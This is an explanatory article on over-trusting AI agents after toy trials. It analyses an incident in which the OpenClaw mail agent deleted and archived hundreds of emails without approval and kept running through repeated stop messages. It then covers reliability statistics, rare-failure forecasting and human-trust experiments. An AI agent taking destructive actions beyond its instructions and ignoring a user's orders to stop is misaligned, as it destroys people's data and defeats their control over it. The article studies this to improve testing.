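# Over-trusting AI agents after small successful trials, and the gap between test environments and real use

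## An agent that worked on a test inbox and failed on a real one

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through tools, such as reading, moving or deleting mail, editing files, or running commands on a computer. A faulty agent can therefore destroy data as well as give bad advice. Many people first try an agent in a toy environment, which is a small, low-stakes setting built or chosen for the trial. Real deployment is the use of an agent on data, accounts or systems whose loss or misuse would matter.

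After watching the agent behave well in the toy environment, the user infers that it will behave well on the real data and deploys it. How reliable that inference is depends on how long the trial ran and how closely the toy environment resembled the real one.

For weeks, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had an agent named OpenClaw sort a test inbox. (Alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.) In February 2026 she gave it the same instruction for her real inbox, and it deleted and archived hundreds of messages without her approval. Other users have reported agents destroying their data, but Yue had run a trial first, and she said publicly that the trial had made her overconfident.

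### The incident

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant by the software developer Peter Steinberger. Users install it on a computer, connect it to mail, calendar and other services, and give it orders through a messaging app. It spread quickly. Willison (2026) reports in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that the two-month-old project had over 114,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. The OpenClaw website opens with the words "Clears your inbox", as Ahmed (2026) quotes it in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

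Yue ran her copy on a Mac mini desktop computer and wrote to it from her phone. On the toy inbox, she had the agent suggest what to archive or delete and wait for her decision, and by her account this worked well. She then told it to check "this inbox too", meaning her real one, and propose what it would remove. She ended the request with "don't action until I tell you to"; Willison (2026) reproduced it on his weblog on 23 February. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from some other accounts when she made this request.

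Yue's screenshots show her asking the agent at 6:00 in the evening what was going on. Its messages list the commands it was running. One fetched up to twenty emails at a time from the inbox. Another carried the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for emails on a list to keep. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes there, which ended the deletion.

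She may have had an easier way to stop it. PC Gamer quotes a user who claimed, in reply to her post, that the single word "stop" makes OpenClaw abort whatever it is doing, and Tom's Hardware reports that readers described the command as hard-coded. Yue's messages contained the word, but never alone. PC Gamer also raises the possibility that the whole story is invented. No particular evidence suggests this, but everything known about the event comes from Yue's own screenshots, posts and replies to other users.

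### Compaction as the explanation

Yue's diagnosis was that her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her original instruction during compaction. Judging that explanation requires knowing how such an agent keeps track of a session.

The language model inside an agent receives only the text that the software passes to it at each step. The software sends the model the conversation so far, and the model answers with a command. The software then runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. A context window is the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction*, an early version of the project's documentation, explains that messages and tool results both accumulate in it. For an agent that sorts mail, the tool results are the mail, so a larger inbox fills the window sooner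 even if the user types no more than before.

Compaction replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary so that the work can continue. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, when a session nears its length limit, or when the model returns an error because the text is too long, the software summarizes the older messages, saves the summary in the session transcript and leaves the recent messages unchanged. The full conversation stays on disk, but the model receives only the summary and the recent messages. An instruction from the start of a task is by then among the older messages. If the summary includes the job (clear out old mail) but omits the condition (wait for approval), the model continues the job without waiting for approval.

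This makes Yue's diagnosis plausible. OpenClaw compacts by default, the explanation fits the difference in size between the inboxes, and experiments on long sessions have reproduced the loss of an instruction in this way. The screenshots do not confirm it, because they show commands and messages but no summary. The session transcript could show whether the saved summary contains the rule, but none of the press reports quotes it.

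Another user suggested that Yue had other instructions telling the agent to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports her reply that she had already deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's instruction files. "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet", she added. A leftover line of that kind could have made the agent more likely to act, with or without compaction. If the agent had permission to archive old mail in the other accounts, a summary might also have carried that permission over to the new inbox.

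Compaction also does not easily explain what happened in the minutes after 6:00. "Do not do that" was a new message, and compaction leaves recent messages intact. Perhaps her messages waited in a queue while the agent finished a run of commands; the user who recommended "stop" also advised repeating it if several tasks were queued. That would be a separate fault from the loss of the original instruction and would need a different fix.

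After the deletion, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act before she approved. Its reply, printed in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it" and ended with an apology and a promise that it would not happen again. Taken literally, the reply means the agent had the rule in view all along, which contradicts Yue's diagnosis that it had lost the rule.

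The reply is weak evidence about the cause, including what was in the agent's context window at 6:00. Yue's question restated the rule, so the model could confirm it without having seen it anywhere else. A language model replies by continuing the text in front of it, and when an upset user describes a broken rule, an admission and an apology are a likely continuation whatever went wrong. The model has no record of the computation that produced the earlier commands. At most it has the text of the conversation, which may have changed with the restart, since Yue had killed the processes and the full history was still on disk.

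The agent also said in its reply that it had now written the rule into MEMORY.md, a file of lasting notes. This claim is more useful than the rest of the reply because anyone with access to the machine could check it. It suggests that the rule had previously existed only in the chat. Tom's Hardware notes that compaction can blur an order given in conversation, while the contents of the memory file survive. OpenClaw can remind the agent to save important notes before compaction. The project's *Compaction* page describes this reminder as automatic, but OpenClaw's *Sessions and memory* advises users to enable it. In Yue's session, the reminder may have been missing or switched off, or it may have run without the agent saving the rule.

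### How much the agent deleted

Accounts differ on how much mail the agent deleted and what kind it was. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, and Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* both report that it deleted the entire inbox. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, puts the figure at over 200 messages. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, puts it at "hundreds". The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* reports the loss of all her mail in one paragraph and hundreds of messages in another. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only an attempt to delete. Tom's Hardware calls the mail personal, while IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* refers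 to professional correspondence.

None of these accounts cites a count from the mailbox. The best-supported estimate is hundreds of messages, some of them only archived. The agent gave that figure in its reply, which included both trashed and archived messages. The commands in the screenshots also fit "hundreds" better than "entire inbox", because they excluded anything newer than 15 February and anything on the list to keep, and Yue stopped the run early.

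Yue could probably have recovered most of the messages. She was using Gmail, according to ASCII's *メタの“AI安全性”責任者、AIエージェントにメールを全部消されそうになる*, and archiving a message in Gmail removes it from the inbox without deleting it. Gmail keeps trashed messages for 30 days, and users can move them back during that time, according to Stony Brook University's *Moving a Gmail Message Out of Trash or Spam*. Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email* describes how an organisation's administrators can restore mail within 25 days of its permanent deletion, but this would not help the owner of a private account. The screenshots do not show the agent emptying the trash. Yue's quoted posts do not make clear whether she got the messages back.

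So the lasting harm may have been slight. But the recovery period is a Gmail feature and had nothing to do with Yue's rule. On a system that deletes immediately, the same behaviour would have caused permanent loss.

### Instructions, permissions and trust

Yue's rule was a standing instruction, which is a user's rule about how the work must be done that holds until the user withdraws it. It forbade deletion, but the agent's permissions allowed it. Permissions are what the software lets an agent do, whatever anyone has told it. An instruction works only if it is in the model's context and the model follows it, while the mail service enforces permissions from outside the model. With read-only access to the real inbox, the agent could not have deleted any email, even if it had lost Yue's instruction entirely.

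Trust is the user's belief that the agent will do what is wanted, and reliance is acting as if it will, for instance by not checking its work. A person may trust an agent and still check its work, or doubt it but rely on it because they have no time to check. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the agent's actual reliability. Over-trust means relying on an agent more than its reliability in the current setting warrants.

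These ideas are older than AI agents. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) trace them to research on automation in workplaces and industry, including John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 paper *Trust in Automation*. The practical aim of that research was to help operators decide when to rely on their machines. Under the definition Benk and Sokol give, trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trust that comes from an agent's advertising is therefore unwarranted, even if the agent happens to work.

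Benk and Sokol also argue that researchers have applied the idea of calibration too broadly. It assumes that someone can tell a correct output from an incorrect one and that the standard stays fixed, but many real decisions meet neither condition. Part of that objection applies to sorting mail, since whether an old message deserves deletion is often a matter of taste. It applies less to Yue's rule, because an agent either waits for approval or does not. The idea of calibrated trust works well for that narrow question if one specifies the setting. Yue's trust may have matched the agent's reliability on the toy inbox quite closely, but the agent was less reliable on the real inbox and her trust had not changed.

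Her over-trust was also narrower than some headlines suggest. She asked only for suggestions, and she questioned the agent while it was working. Her mistake was relying on one sentence in a chat to restrain an agent that had permission to delete. She attributed the mistake to the trial: "Got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox for weeks".

Yue studies AI systems that depart from their instructions, so ignorance of the danger is a poor explanation for why the trial persuaded her. In her posts, she gives the length of the trial in weeks but not the number of runs, and it is unclear how much confidence even a long string of successes would have justified.

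It is also unclear how the inboxes differed apart from size. Yue named size, which matters if compaction was the cause. The work in her other accounts may also have mattered, and so may her edits to the instruction files, depending on when she made them.

At the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona the following week, Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, cited the case and asked how people can make sure that agents are "rigorously tested" before they delegate to them. If Yue's diagnosis is right, a test that revealed the failure would have had to use a copy of the inbox with enough mail to fill the context window, then check that the agent still waited for approval. The tester would also have had to try using the phone to stop the agent in the middle of a run, which users have little reason to do when an agent behaves well. Another month of testing on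 the same toy inbox would probably have revealed neither problem.

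## What a run of successes can prove: the statistics

Suppose Summer Yue ran her agent on the test inbox once a day for 30 days, and it waited for her approval every time. How much that record proves depends on how often an unreliable agent would produce the same record by luck.

### The bound after a clean run

Let p be the probability that the agent breaks the rule in any one session. If the sessions are independent, the agent follows the rule in all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. (When all the attempts are at the same task, researchers who test agents call this probability pass^k, where k is the number of attempts.) An agent that breaks the rule in 2% of sessions has a probability of 0.98^30, or about 55%, of completing 30 sessions without breaking it. At one session a day, most people who tried such an agent for a month would see no failures.

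To find an upper bound on p, take the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an agent completes 30 sessions without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 9.5%, so an agent that fails nearly one time in ten could still have produced this record. The bound means that if the true rate were any higher, a clean run of this length would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 9.5%.

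When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the equation reduces to approximately np = 3. The upper bound after n clean trials is therefore about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. By the same rule, ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean sessions, which is more than eight years at one session a day.

| Clean sessions | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Rule of three | Chance that an agent failing in 2% of sessions passes |
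|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 82% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 55% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 13% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | practically zero |

These are best cases, in which the agent never fails. If it fails once during the test, the tester needs about 4,700 sessions to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000.

### What the bound assumes

The formula holds only if the sessions are independent trials. A session in which the agent handles a hundred messages is not a hundred trials of the approval rule, because an agent that has lost the rule will probably ignore it for every later message. Thirty sessions on the same few dozen test messages may also count as fewer than thirty trials, because each session nearly repeats the last.

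The system must also stay the same throughout. A new model version, an edited instruction file, a newly connected account or a repair can change the failure rate, and strictly speaking the count of clean sessions then starts again. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and that only a long clean run after the fix gives confidence that it did not.

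The assumption that matters most here is that the test sessions come from the same population as the real ones. Suppose that compaction occurs in a share c of the real sessions. The real failure rate is then

c × (failure rate with compaction) + (1 − c) × (failure rate without compaction).

Trials on an inbox too small to trigger compaction measure only the failure rate without compaction. If compaction occurs in half of real sessions and the agent loses the approval rule in 40% of those, it will fail in at least 20% of real sessions. A tester could run 3,000 sessions on the toy inbox without a failure, get the upper bound on the failure rate there down to 0.1%, and learn nothing about that 20%. If Yue's diagnosis is right, her trial was of this kind.

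Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and they knew of no method for calculating its reliability in one environment from tests in another. Engineers who work with steel can overload a part and infer that it will survive normal use. Software rarely allows this inference, because it fails on specific combinations of events and there is usually no single stress to increase. Compaction is a partial exception, because testers can force it in every session, but only if they know to do so. Thirty clean sessions with forced compaction would put the failure rate with compaction below 9.5%.

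### Frequent small errors and rare large ones

The bound covers how often an agent fails, regardless of how much harm each failure does. Expected loss, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by the harm it does, includes both. For example, an agent might make two kinds of mistake. In 10% of sessions, it archives a message it should have left alone, and the user spends five minutes finding it. In one session in 1,000, it permanently deletes records that take 200 hours to reconstruct. The average time lost per session is half a minute from archiving and 12 minutes from deletion. Yet a trial of 30 sessions has a 96% chance of revealing the archiving mistake and a 3% chance of revealing the deletion. The user will probably notice the archiving mistake, correct it, and move on to real data with nearly all of the expected loss remaining.

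The same arithmetic gives the failure rate at which the agent stops saving time overall. If the agent saves 15 minutes a session and a failure loses the user 200 hours, the agent saves time only if it fails less than once in 800 sessions. Ruling out a higher rate takes about 2,400 sessions without a failure. If the user can restore the deleted mail in an hour, as Gmail's 30-day trash might allow, the limit rises to one failure in four sessions, and 11 sessions without a failure are enough to rule out a higher rate. An individual can gain far more by making the failure reversible than by extending the trial.

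Expected loss is an average, so it is a poor guide to losses that a person cannot absorb. Saving 15 minutes a day, for example, does not bring back the only copy of a thesis. The risk also grows with use. If an agent has a probability p of failing in each session, the chance of at least one failure in n sessions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails once in 1,000 sessions therefore has a 31% chance of failing at least once in a year of one session a day.

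### What the user knew beforehand

Most people know something about an agent before they start a trial. Bayesian statistics represents this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then revises those probabilities using the trial's results.

Suppose a user gives even odds that the agent is sound, failing once in 1,000 sessions, or faulty, failing in 2% of them. A sound agent has a 97% chance of completing 30 sessions without a failure, and a faulty one has a 55% chance. By Bayes' theorem, a clean run raises the probability that the agent is sound from 50% to 64%. A user who started at 90% ends at 94%. Both users had most of their final confidence before the trial began. If the fault appears only after compaction and the toy inbox never triggers compaction, a faulty agent is as likely to pass as a sound one, so a clean run of any length should leave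 the first user at 50%.

A user who knows nothing about an agent's reliability might treat every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The probability that the next session succeeds after n successes is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 97% after 30 sessions. But the same assumption gives only a 51% chance that the next 30 sessions will all succeed. Littlewood and Strigini derive a similar result for software that runs continuously. An observer who starts with no knowledge of a program and sees it run for some period without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing.

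They also calculate how strong a prior must be to support a large claim. In their example, a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has run for a thousand hours in testing without failing. One prior that would support this claim already gives the program a 46% chance of lasting the million hours, and the thousand hours of testing raise that to 50%.

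So a strong prior can justify confidence after a short trial if the prior is itself justified. Littlewood and Strigini accept several grounds for such a prior in principle, including the record of similar products, designs that change little from trusted ones, and simplicity. They add that a new product may differ from the old ones in ways that matter, and that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. For a mail agent, good grounds would be a record of thousands of sessions by other users with the same version, the same settings and mailboxes of similar size. OpenClaw's stars on GitHub are weak grounds, since people can bookmark a project without running it. Read-only access is better than either, because confidence that the agent will not delete mail then hardly depends on how the agent behaves.

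### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants met this problem long before AI agents existed, because they need failure rates far below 1 in 1,000. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, or once every ten billion hours on average. A tester running one copy would wait an average of about 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the wait would still be 114 years.

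Finding and fixing faults helps less as testing goes on. The faults that cause errors most frequently are often found early, so later testing finds ever rarer ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Another proposed solution is to multiply probabilities. If an agent attempts a forbidden action once in 1,000 sessions, and a second agent that checks its work misses one in 1,000 such actions, the pair should let one through once in a million sessions. This is correct only if the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that testers cannot confirm independence at this level, because they would have to observe joint failures, which are as rare as failures of the whole system. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program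 processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Similarly, a mailbox big enough to trigger compaction in an agent could also trigger it in the agent that checks its work.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths,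 so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that autonomous cars do no worse on those measures.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that nobody develops a car without taking many precautions, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. The objection is fair, and it makes the conclusion depend on how good the precautions are. The contributor still finds the simple calculation useful for exposing claims of great safety that rest on too little evidence.

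Very reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence for that reliability came from operating very many copies, after people already depended on them. Littlewood and Strigini also discuss the alternative of designing the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be so reliable. Under British nuclear industry guidelines, for example, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

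The requirements for a mail agent are less strict, and testing can go further. Butler and Finelli show that testing takes less time when a system receives few inputs in use and testers can run it quickly. If it receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing become 16 days. They set this case aside because a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second. An agent that sorts mail once a day is closer to the slow system. Its developer could run 3,000 sessions in parallel on copies of large mailboxes and have a script check whether the agent deleted anything before getting approval. An individual with one inbox cannot easily do this, but could look for an agent whose developer has.

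### Forecasting failures that have not yet occurred

A developer with many users needs lower failure rates than any one of those users does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion people running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure could occur many times. Ordinary test scores do not measure failure rates that low. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, note that near-perfect scores can hide the difference between a model that is right 99.9% of the time and one that is right 99.999%. By the rule of three, showing 99.999% reliability takes about 300,000 trials without an error.

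Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each trial. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close a model came to failing. A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can get a safe answer a thousand times and then a harmful one. For each test query, the paper estimates an elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. A test in which every answer was safe still yields these probabilities, and the highest ones usually account for much of the risk.

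The forecast extends the top of that list. The more queries one draws, the higher the worst elicitation probability among them, and Jones and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the number of queries often multiplies the negative logarithm of that probability by about the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The negative logarithm (base 10) has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of three quarters. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 2.25 and then to 1.69. The worst query in 100,000 should therefore elicit the behaviour about one time in 50, although nobody has seen it do so. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores instead of using two points.

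Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across their tests of the worst query, about a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk. They also had a model answer multiple-choice questions under system prompts (a developer's directions for a particular application) drawn from a pool of 100,000. They forecast the highest probability that the model would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with an average error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concede that such answers may not match what a model does in open-ended situations.

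Applying this to an inbox agent would take many test sessions. A tester can read the probability of one specific unwanted sentence from the model in a single pass, but has to sample repeatedly when many different outputs would count as the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues drew 100 or even 500 answers per query in such cases. To estimate how often an agent loses an approval rule, a tester would have to repeat whole sessions. Testing 100 mailboxes 100 times each would take 10,000 sessions, more than three times what the zero-failure bound requires for a rate of 1 in 1,000.

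Another group of methods needs fewer samples to estimate a small probability for a given query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The researchers alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the original fails once in 10,000 times and the altered version once in 10, then 500 samples from the altered version will contain about 50 failures. Each counts for roughly a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate is about 0.05 failures in 500 samples, or one in 10,000. The researchers report matching the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

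The weak point is the altered model, which may fail often but in different ways from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calls this under-coverage. If the altered model seldom produces the failures the original is prone to, the estimate becomes erratic or collapses. A reader raised a similar objection to *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose method mixes the original model with one that fails often, then extrapolates back to the original. If the mixed-in model favours one insult and the original another, the extrapolation tracks the wrong insult. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and shift effort towards half-finished outputs that seem to be heading for a failure, judging by the model's internal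 activations.

With all of these methods, the tester still has to choose the inputs. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same population, and they did not study cases where the two differ. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that the forecast by Jones and colleagues usually errs on the side of caution, but can be too low when the test set lacks a rare kind of input that the model often fails on. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) adds that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecast based only on the common inputs can succeed. It proposes fine-tuning the model to make its worst failures easier to predict, which developers can do but users cannot.

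Compaction could make the forecast fail in this way. If an agent always waits for approval while the rule is in its context window, its elicitation probability would be near zero in every toy session. The forecast would then have no near misses to extrapolate from, even if the agent later deleted mail in every session where compaction removed the rule.

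## Experiments on how people come to trust an AI system

A few weeks of success on a test inbox made Yue confident enough to connect her real one, though that success could prove little. Researchers have studied how such confidence arises by controlling how often an AI system is right and measuring how much people then rely on it. In most of these experiments, the system only gives advice, and the person decides whether to take it.

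### Trust before any track record

A common explanation of over-trust is that each success adds a little trust, until the user trusts the system more than it deserves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this explanation.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Only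 some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

The table gives the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
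| 4, chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The levels differ between experiments partly because the fifth question differed. In the first two, it was one of the questions the participant felt least sure about. In the third, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser was always wrong. In the fourth, participants were also confident, but the adviser was right about half the time.

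In each experiment, the adviser's record mattered only when participants received feedback. In the third experiment, participants with feedback followed the adviser with the perfect record 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Those without feedback followed the consistently wrong adviser slightly more often than the helpful one, 48% against 38%, but this difference could be due to chance. In the second experiment, the three advisers did equally well.

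The 67% figure is the closest to Yue's case. These participants had the right answer and were nearly certain of it, but after the AI system's four confirmed successes on other questions, two thirds of them switched to a false one.

Participants may already have trusted the chatbot before its four successes. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, when the chatbot had no record, it persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it. After four successes it persuaded 90%, an increase that could be due to chance, and after a mixed record it persuaded 55%. Jones, Wong and colleagues conclude that people's trust in these systems starts high and falls when they learn of errors, while successes add little.

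If that is right, trust comes before a good trial rather than from it, as the usual account has it. Yue's weeks with the toy inbox may have created little of her trust and only failed to reduce what she had at the start. The two accounts call for different remedies. If success creates the trust, the danger grows with every uneventful week. But if users trust the system from the beginning, a trial protects them only if it can produce failures that would lower their trust, and an easy trial leaves them about as trusting as they would be without one.

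The evidence that errors reduce trust is stronger than the evidence that successes do not increase it. A rate of 83% leaves little room to rise. The comparison was also uneven, because the chatbot argued for the truth in most of the first conversations but only half of the last ones. When Jones, Wong and colleagues compared conversations with the same mix of true and false positions, a perfect record raised the chatbot's success from 74% to 90%. They had not planned this analysis, and the effect was weaker against a different baseline.

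The third experiment also provides some evidence that confirmed successes increase trust. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, and the adviser with a perfect record persuaded 67% of those who received it and 38% of those who did not. But the feedback also showed participants that two of the answers they had been surest of were wrong, which may have made them more willing to follow any adviser.

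Some of the initial reliance also comes from persuasion rather than trust. A chatbot can argue for its answer, and in the third experiment conversations persuaded 42% of participants, while a bare statement of the answer persuaded 17%. An agent that sorts mail has less opportunity to argue. The most defensible reading is that much of people's reliance exists before they use the system, confirmed successes may increase it somewhat, and confirmed errors reduce it considerably. But Yue started with a toy inbox and a rule that the agent had to wait for approval, so she must have had some doubts, and the trial may have dispelled them.

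A good record helped the chatbot more than it helped human advisers, whose success hardly depended on whether they had been right before. Jones, Wong and colleagues suggest that people may think of software as deterministic, and so expect its past behaviour to predict its future behaviour better than a person's would. They also suggest that the human advisers, who often knew little about the questions, may have undermined correct answers with poor explanations.

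### Learning with and without feedback

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) also found that people learn little from experience when nobody gives them the right answers. (XAI is explainable AI, meaning systems that show something about how they reached an output.) In the study, 418 people in the United Kingdom judged an AI system's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions. With each image they saw a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the pixels that had influenced it, but they never saw the true diagnosis. Over the 15 cases, their ratings of trust came no closer to the system's actual performance.

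A warning beforehand did help participants rate individual cases. One group saw examples in which slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture greatly changed the prediction, although the lesion was the same. These participants learned something from seeing when the system fails that they did not learn from watching it work. However, the warning explained much less of the variation in calibration than the set of cases each participant happened to see. The study also measured ratings, which may not match what people would do.

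People can learn quite subtle things about a system when they get immediate feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI system's claim about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence in that claim. They judged whether the claim was correct and immediately found out whether they were right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. The system was right half the time in every group, but how its confidence related to its accuracy differed between groups.

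| What the stated confidence meant | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| High when right, low when wrong | 62% | 86% |
| Too high throughout | 55% | 87% |
| Too low throughout | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed: low when right, high when wrong | 42% | 69% |

People facing an overconfident system learned to discount it. They accepted 62% of its wrong claims at first and 19% by the end. The reversed signal was much harder to learn. In the last 20 trials, 44% of participants in that group had still not learned to use it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

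Li and Steyvers describe the learning with two equations. If the system reports confidence c, the person believes it is right with probability v, where

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is the weight they give to the stated confidence. After each trial, the person compares v with the outcome, which is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. Baseline trust then changes by the difference multiplied by a learning rate, and w changes by a similar rule.

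The average starting value of b was 0.60, so participants expected a system reporting 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.2, one error would lower that estimate to about 62%. Thirty successes without an error would raise it from 65% to about 87%, with each success adding less than the one before.

For someone who has seen 30 successes and nothing else, 87% is not an excessive estimate. It is below the 97% that Bayes' theorem gives a user who began with no opinion. A learner of this kind would over-trust the agent only when applying the 87% from the toy inbox to an inbox where the agent is less reliable.

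Sorting mail gives good feedback on only some of what an agent does. Yue could see at once whether the agent had waited for her approval, so on that point she resembled the participants who received the correct answers. But a user may not discover for months, if ever, whether the agent was right to suggest archiving a particular message. Prompt feedback also does not help with a failure that the trial does not trigger. The participants in the dots experiment saw the system fail in about 25 of their 50 trials, whereas Yue reported that her workflow had been working for weeks.

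### Carrying trust from one task to another

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how people's expectations change when the same assistant moves to a different kind of work. Their 240 participants did ten trials of each of three tasks, in random order: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted the assistant to be right in 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the picture trials. In every trial, participants chose whether to let the assistant answer or to answer themselves, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to get the next one right.

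Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction but too little. The standard of comparison was Bayesian. Before each task, participants said what they would believe about the assistant if its next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. From these replies the researchers calculated n₀, the number of past trials that the person's initial belief was worth. After trial t, the belief should move by

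(outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t),

where the outcome is 1 or 0. Someone who starts at 70% with an n₀ of 10 should drop by 0.7/11, or about 6 points, after one error. Participants moved about half as far as the formula prescribes, after successes as well as failures. Some of this shortfall may be a measurement effect, since errors in estimating n₀ would also tend to make people look sluggish.

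Participants carried some of their expectations of the assistant from one task to the next, even though its accuracy in one was unrelated to its accuracy in the other. For every 10 points higher a participant's final estimate was in one task, their first estimate in the next was 3 to 4 points higher. The assistant's actual accuracy in one task also predicted what people expected in the next, as long as the analysis left out their own final estimates. General optimism cannot explain this, because the order of the tasks was random.

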